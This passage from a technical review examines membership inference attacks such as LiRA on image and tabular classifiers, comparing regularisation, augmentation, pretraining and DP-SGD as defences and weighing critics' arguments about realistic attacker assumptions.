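Purifier and Diffence would probably do badly on mislabelled images if the underlying model had no other defence. Diffence keeps every predicted label. If a classifier has memorised the label "truck" for a photograph of people, Diffence will return "truck". A model that had not trained on the photograph would rarely do so. Purifier changes some labels, but only enough to close the gap in accuracy between training images and new ones. For a model that is right on all of its training images and 94% of new ones, it would swap 6% of members' labels, so 94% of mislabelled members would keep the wrong label that reveals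 their membership.

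## Realistic attackers and ordinary regularisation

Canary tests are designed to find the worst case. A research group in Tarragona, Spain, thinks that researchers have also overstated the risk in ordinary cases, by attacking models that overfit, giving attackers information they wouldn't have, and assuming that half of all candidates are members. The group argues that ordinary regularisation, the standard techniques developers already use against overfitting, protects members well enough with little or no loss of accuracy. Its experiments support this for the average record but don't settle whether regularisation protects the most exposed ones.

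### LiRA against well-regularised models

Jebreel, Sánchez, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, ran LiRA on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, German traffic signs and purchase records. For each set-up they trained 256 models on random halves of the data, then attacked each model in turn with the others as reference models. They compared three ways of training:

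- The baseline follows Carlini and colleagues' recipe. For images, this includes mild augmentation, which flips and shifts the training images and usually blanks out a square.
- The regularised version uses stronger augmentation, including rotation, colour changes and CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion. It also doubles the weight decay and adds dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step. Purchase records get only the dropout and weight decay.
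- The pretrained version starts from a network already trained on ImageNet and fine-tunes it briefly with similar techniques.

| Data and training | Accuracy on new data | Test loss ÷ training loss | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, baseline | 93.6% | 71.0 | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10, regularised | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.7% |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100, baseline | 69.3% | 10.2 | 15.8% |
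| CIFAR-100, regularised | 68.2% | 1.5 | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained | 83.6% | 1.8 | 2.4% |
| Traffic signs, baseline | 98.7% | 1.4 | 0.3% |
| Traffic signs, pretrained | 98.9% | 1.0 | 0.1% |
| Purchase records, baseline | 94.9% | 1.7 | 4.5% |
| Purchase records, regularised | 93.2% | 1.2 | 0.8% |

On CIFAR-10, regularisation removed almost three-quarters of the leak and slightly improved accuracy, but it lowered accuracy by 1.1 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.7 points on purchase records.

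The table gives results for standard LiRA, which estimates the spread of scores separately for each record. A variant that uses one spread for all records did better against the stronger CIFAR-10 models, finding 3.5% of members in the regularised model and 0.8% in the pretrained one. An attacker would choose that variant, so the protection is a little weaker than the table suggests. Attackers who couldn't train reference models on the candidate records did worse, finding at most 1.5% and 0.3%.

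Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues recommend the ratio of test loss to training loss as a warning sign because a developer can calculate it without running an attack. The baseline CIFAR-10 model was only six percentage points less accurate on new images than on its training images, but its loss on the new images was 71 times as high. Across 41 set-ups, models with a higher ratio generally leaked more, and those with a ratio below 2 were much less vulnerable.

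The ratio is only a rough guide to leakage. The CIFAR-10 baseline has a ratio seven times that of the CIFAR-100 baseline but leaks less, and the purchase baseline leaks 4.5% of members with a ratio of 1.7. A low ratio can also mean the model has learned very little. One model with extreme weight decay had a perfect ratio of 1.00 but an accuracy of 18.9%. Both losses are averages, so a few memorised records hardly affect the ratio.

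### Which techniques do the most

Stronger augmentation gave the best trade-off between privacy and accuracy in a separate test with a smaller CIFAR-10 network. With only flips and shifts, LiRA found 8.5% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Blanking out squares reduced this to 5.9%, and using rotation, colour changes and CutMix instead reduced it to 1.9%. Accuracy stayed between 93.0% and 93.8%.

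Dropout reduced accuracy more. Adding 25% dropout to the model that leaked 5.9% cut the leak to 2.2% and lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 92.2%. With 50% dropout, the leak fell to 1.0% and accuracy to 90.0%.

Khalil and colleagues, from the same group, also got good results from weight decay. On purchase records, it lowered attack AUC from 0.57 to 0.52 and raised accuracy by almost one point, whereas DP-SGD lowered accuracy by 26 points. On CIFAR-10, weight decay with 25% dropout raised accuracy from 87.9% to 91.8%, but the attacker's advantage fell only from 22 to 15 percentage points. Raising dropout to 50% halved the remaining advantage but lowered accuracy by seven points. These tests used only loss and entropy attacks, so they don't measure how well the models would resist LiRA.

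Label smoothing is also used against overfitting, but it raised the attack's AUC on CIFAR-10 from 0.60 to 0.67 in the same tests. This is consistent with the earlier evidence that it can expose members.

Augmentation may have a weakness too, because a model trained on shifted copies of a photograph becomes unusually consistent on those copies, and an attacker can test for that. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) trained CIFAR-10 models on 2,500 images and found that heavy augmentation made such an attack stronger, even though the models generalised better. In *How Does Data Augmentation Affect Privacy in Machine Learning?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) designed an attack that uses all the altered copies of a record together. It did better against some models trained with augmentation than earlier attacks did against models trained without it.

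Later evidence is more favourable to augmentation. *Membership-Doctor* tested six datasets and found that augmentation reduced leakage overall, even when the attacker also queried altered copies. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues gave LiRA 18 flipped and shifted versions of each image, so their results partly account for this weakness. They did not query rotated or recoloured copies, which the regularised models had also trained on.

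### How much a positive guess is worth

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of an attacker's "member" guesses that are right. If π is the share of candidates who are members,

PPV = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

With a TPR of 2.7% and an FPR of 0.1%, the PPV is 96% if half the candidates are members. If only 1,000 of 100,000 candidates are members, the attack correctly flags 27 of them but also wrongly flags 99 of the 99,000 non-members, so the PPV falls to 21%.

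Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues measured PPV for an attacker who can't see which of the target's records are members and so can't tune a threshold on them. The attacker finds the threshold that would give the desired false-positive rate on each reference model, then uses the median. At a nominal false-positive rate of 0.1%, the results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Training | PPV, 10% of candidates are members | PPV, 1% are members |
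|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 92% | 51% |
| Regularised | 73% | 22% |
| Pretrained | 37% | 5% |

Borrowing the threshold did little harm at this false-positive rate. On the regularised models, the LiRA variant with a single spread had an actual rate of 0.103%, almost exactly as intended. The PPVs are low mainly because members are rare and the attack detects few of them.

A stricter threshold makes the attacker's guesses more reliable but is harder to calibrate. With 25,000 non-members, a false-positive rate of 0.001% allows only 0.25 false positives, so an attacker tuning on the target has to set the threshold above the highest-scoring non-member, which guarantees a PPV of 100%. With borrowed thresholds instead, standard LiRA's PPV on the regularised models fell to 67% when 1% of candidates were members.

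The results varied widely around that average. The actual false-positive rate averaged 0.033%, with a standard deviation 14 times as large. A single bad threshold among the 256 models, with a false-positive rate of about 7.5%, could produce those figures. The single-spread variant was steadier, with an average PPV of 80%. It found 0.64% of members, or about 160 people out of 25,000. Even in this more realistic test, an attacker could identify a small group of people as members and usually be right.

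PPV also depends on what the attacker already knows. Someone who knows that a patient attended the clinic that built the model might start with a 30% probability that the patient's record was in the training data, rather than 1%. The same TPR of 2.7% and FPR of 0.1% would then raise that probability to 92%. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues accept that an attacker can use even a less reliable guess to choose someone to investigate further.

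Like the true-positive rate, PPV is an average over records. The most exposed image in Aerni and colleagues' undefended CIFAR-10 models had a true-positive rate of 99.9% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, both measured for that image alone. A positive guess about that image would be correct 91% of the time even if the image had only a 1% prior chance of being a member.

### Whether attacks find the same records twice

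Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues repeated the regularised CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times, changing only the random choices. They counted an image as flagged in a run if LiRA detected it in at least one of the 128 models trained on it. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, for any two runs, about half of the images flagged in either run were flagged in both. Of the 4,833 images flagged in at least one run, only 367 (7.6%) were flagged in all 12.

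Agreement among 12 runs is a strict test, however. If every vulnerable image had a 90% chance of being flagged in each run, only 28% of them would be flagged in all 12. LiRA's ranking of the images varied less between runs than its list of flagged images. On average, two runs shared 330 of their 500 highest-ranked images, and most images that dropped out of the top 1% stayed in the top 3%. Developers who want to know which records need extra protection are therefore better off using the ranking, preferably combined from several runs.

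Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues say that the disagreement doesn't show that a released model is safe. If the model a hospital released exposes a patient, it doesn't help that patient that retraining might have exposed someone else. Some images in the same experiment were also severely exposed. A much stricter test was passed by 401 images in at least one of the 12 runs, though by none in all 12. To pass, an image had to be detected by LiRA in at least 64 of the 128 models trained on it and in none of the 128 others.

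*Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) examined a different kind of inconsistency by keeping the target model fixed and changing only the attacker's random choices. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, repeated runs of each of six leading attacks shared less than 40% of the members they found. The paper also measures an attack's coverage, which is the set of members found by at least one run. An attacker can combine the results of repeated runs, so a single test may understate how many people are exposed, although the false positives also accumulate.

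### Five conditions for a real threat

In their critical review, Jebreel and colleagues propose five conditions that an attack must meet to be a real threat:

1. Membership must reveal something sensitive.
2. The target's accuracy on training data must be at most 10 points higher than on new data.
3. The target's accuracy must be within 5% of the best published result.
4. The attack's PPV must be at least 95% when 10% of candidates are members.
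5. The attack must be affordable.

An evaluation of 13 attacks covered 61 combinations of attack and dataset. Of the 37 combinations with enough information to judge overfitting, 27 used an overfitted model. Of the 50 with a known model accuracy, only 12 used a model with competitive accuracy. The attack reached the required positive predictive value (PPV) in 16 of the 61 combinations. No attack met all the conditions at once.

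This shows that researchers have mostly attacked unrealistic models, but the attacks might still work on better ones. Some of the conditions are also too strict. The best published CIFAR-10 accuracy was 99.5%, so even the regularised model above, with 94.1%, would not count as competitive. According to the review, LiRA requires too much computation in most realistic scenarios, yet Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues trained all 256 CIFAR-10 models in about 29 hours on one consumer graphics card. The objection about computation is much stronger for large language models.

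An attacker who starts with a 10% suspicion that a record was in the training data needs a likelihood ratio of 171 to reach a PPV of 95%. If δ is negligible, differential privacy with an ε below 5.1, the natural logarithm of 171, rules that out for every record and every attack. A developer who accepts the critics' standard could therefore use less noise than an ε of 1 requires. But if the attacker starts at 50%, ε must be below 2.9.

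Jebreel and colleagues object that a match may be the wrong person, and they extend this into what they call the membership paradox. Only data covering a whole population would remove that doubt, but then everyone would already know who is in the data. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (Domingo-Ferrer, 2025) takes this argument from official statistics, where a person who looks unique in a small sample is less likely to be unique in the population. As before, the argument is weak if the attacker has the full record or if membership itself is the secret.

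*Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) objects that if the members and non-members in a membership inference test all have lung cancer, discovering who was in the training data reveals nobody's diagnosis. This is true of the test, because researchers draw both groups from the same population so that the attack can't succeed just by recognising cancer patients. But a real attacker can submit the record of someone whose diagnosis is unknown, and finding that person in the training data would reveal it.

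*A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) explains that theorists also use membership attacks to prove that no differentially private method can reach a given accuracy on certain tasks. These proofs don't depend on any real attacker.

### What pretraining leaves exposed

In Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues' tests, pretraining gave the most accurate models and, on images, the lowest leakage, but it protects only the data used for fine-tuning. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) argue in *Position* that calling such a model "private" is misleading, because it can still leak its pretraining data. People may have put that data online for another purpose, or someone else may have posted it without their knowledge. *Inside the Black Box* (2024) studies attacks that look for pretraining data in fine-tuned language models, and warns that neglecting this risk can create a false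 sense of privacy.

The benefit of pretraining may also be smaller on sensitive data. Tramèr and colleagues point out that ImageNet includes every class in CIFAR-10, so a model pretrained on ImageNet has already been trained to recognise cats and aeroplanes. Medical images have less in common with ordinary photographs. Without further training, one large pretrained model classified only 59.6% of the tissue images in the PatchCamelyon dataset correctly, barely better than guessing. Fine-tuning can make up some of the difference.

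*Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* (2024) found that leakage from fine-tuned models falls as a power law in the number of private examples per class. A hospital with thousands of scans of a common disease and 20 of a rare one should therefore expect the patients with the rare disease to be more exposed.

LiRA may also miss some of what a fine-tuned model leaks. In *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* (Bai, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025), LiRA was the best attack in most tests, but the Inverse Hessian Attack, which uses the model's parameters, did better on PatchCamelyon with plenty of training data.

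### When the training data contain a near-duplicate

An attacker can also misidentify the exact record a model trained on while being right about its contents. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* fine-tuned a language model on news articles, many of which appear on several sites in slightly different versions. The researchers set LiRA's threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, using reference models that had trained on neither the article nor its near-duplicates. When the target model had trained on a near-duplicate but not on the article itself, LiRA classified the article as a member 99.7% of the time.

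Removing the closest near-duplicates and retraining still left false-positive rates above 90%, because less similar ones remained. Training the reference models on more of the near-duplicates reduced false positives. In a test with eight near-duplicates per article and an intended false-positive rate of 5%, the actual rate was 70% when the reference models had trained on one of the eight and 6% when they had trained on four. An outsider would rarely know which near-duplicates to include.

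How much a model learns from an exact record, beyond what it learns from near-duplicates, depends on its training task. CIFAR-10 classifiers learned almost everything from near-duplicates that they would have learned from the exact image, and an attack to detect the image itself had an AUC of 0.52. The news model retained some trace of the exact wording, and the attack's AUC was 0.75. To check that this wasn't just a difference between images and text, the researchers trained the same language model on the same records for two tasks. The attack's AUC was 0.53 when the model learned to classify the texts and 1.00 when it learned to predict their words.

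Mistaking a near-duplicate of a training record for the record itself is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use membership inference as proof in a copyright dispute. For privacy, the consequence depends on whose record was in the training data. If a hospital trained on a different X-ray of the same patient, the attacker is wrong about the scan but has still learned that the patient was in the data. If the similar X-ray belongs to someone else, the attacker has identified the wrong person.

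### Average risk and worst-case risk

The critics and the researchers who test canaries mostly measure different things, so both can be right about the same model. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues estimate how many members an outsider can find in a well-trained model, and how often those identifications are correct. Aerni and colleagues estimate how exposed the most vulnerable record is to an attacker who knows the defence. In the canary tests, three defences that each leaked about 2% of ordinary images leaked between 10% and 74% of canaries. The regularised model's 2.7% is therefore weak evidence about its most exposed records.

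The two groups disagree more directly about whether vulnerability is a property of the record. Aerni and colleagues found one image that LiRA detected in almost every undefended model trained on it. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues conclude that vulnerability also depends heavily on chance during training. Regularisation may explain the difference, since they note that overconfident models behave more consistently between training runs. They also use a much stricter false-positive rate, which may matter too.

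The other direct disagreement is about DP-SGD. Jebreel and colleagues recommend ordinary regularisation instead, and argue that in healthcare even a 1% drop in performance can have serious consequences. But regularisation also lowered accuracy by more than a point on two of the datasets above, and the critics mainly object to DP-SGD with enough noise for a meaningful guarantee. Aerni and colleagues used far less noise and kept accuracy at 91% while protecting most canaries.

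Neither side has compared that version of DP-SGD with strong regularisation on the same canaries. CutMix might protect a mislabelled photograph by repeatedly mixing its label with others, or the model might memorise the photograph anyway. Testing this would require training only 64 regularised models, which would take less than eight hours at Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues' training speed.
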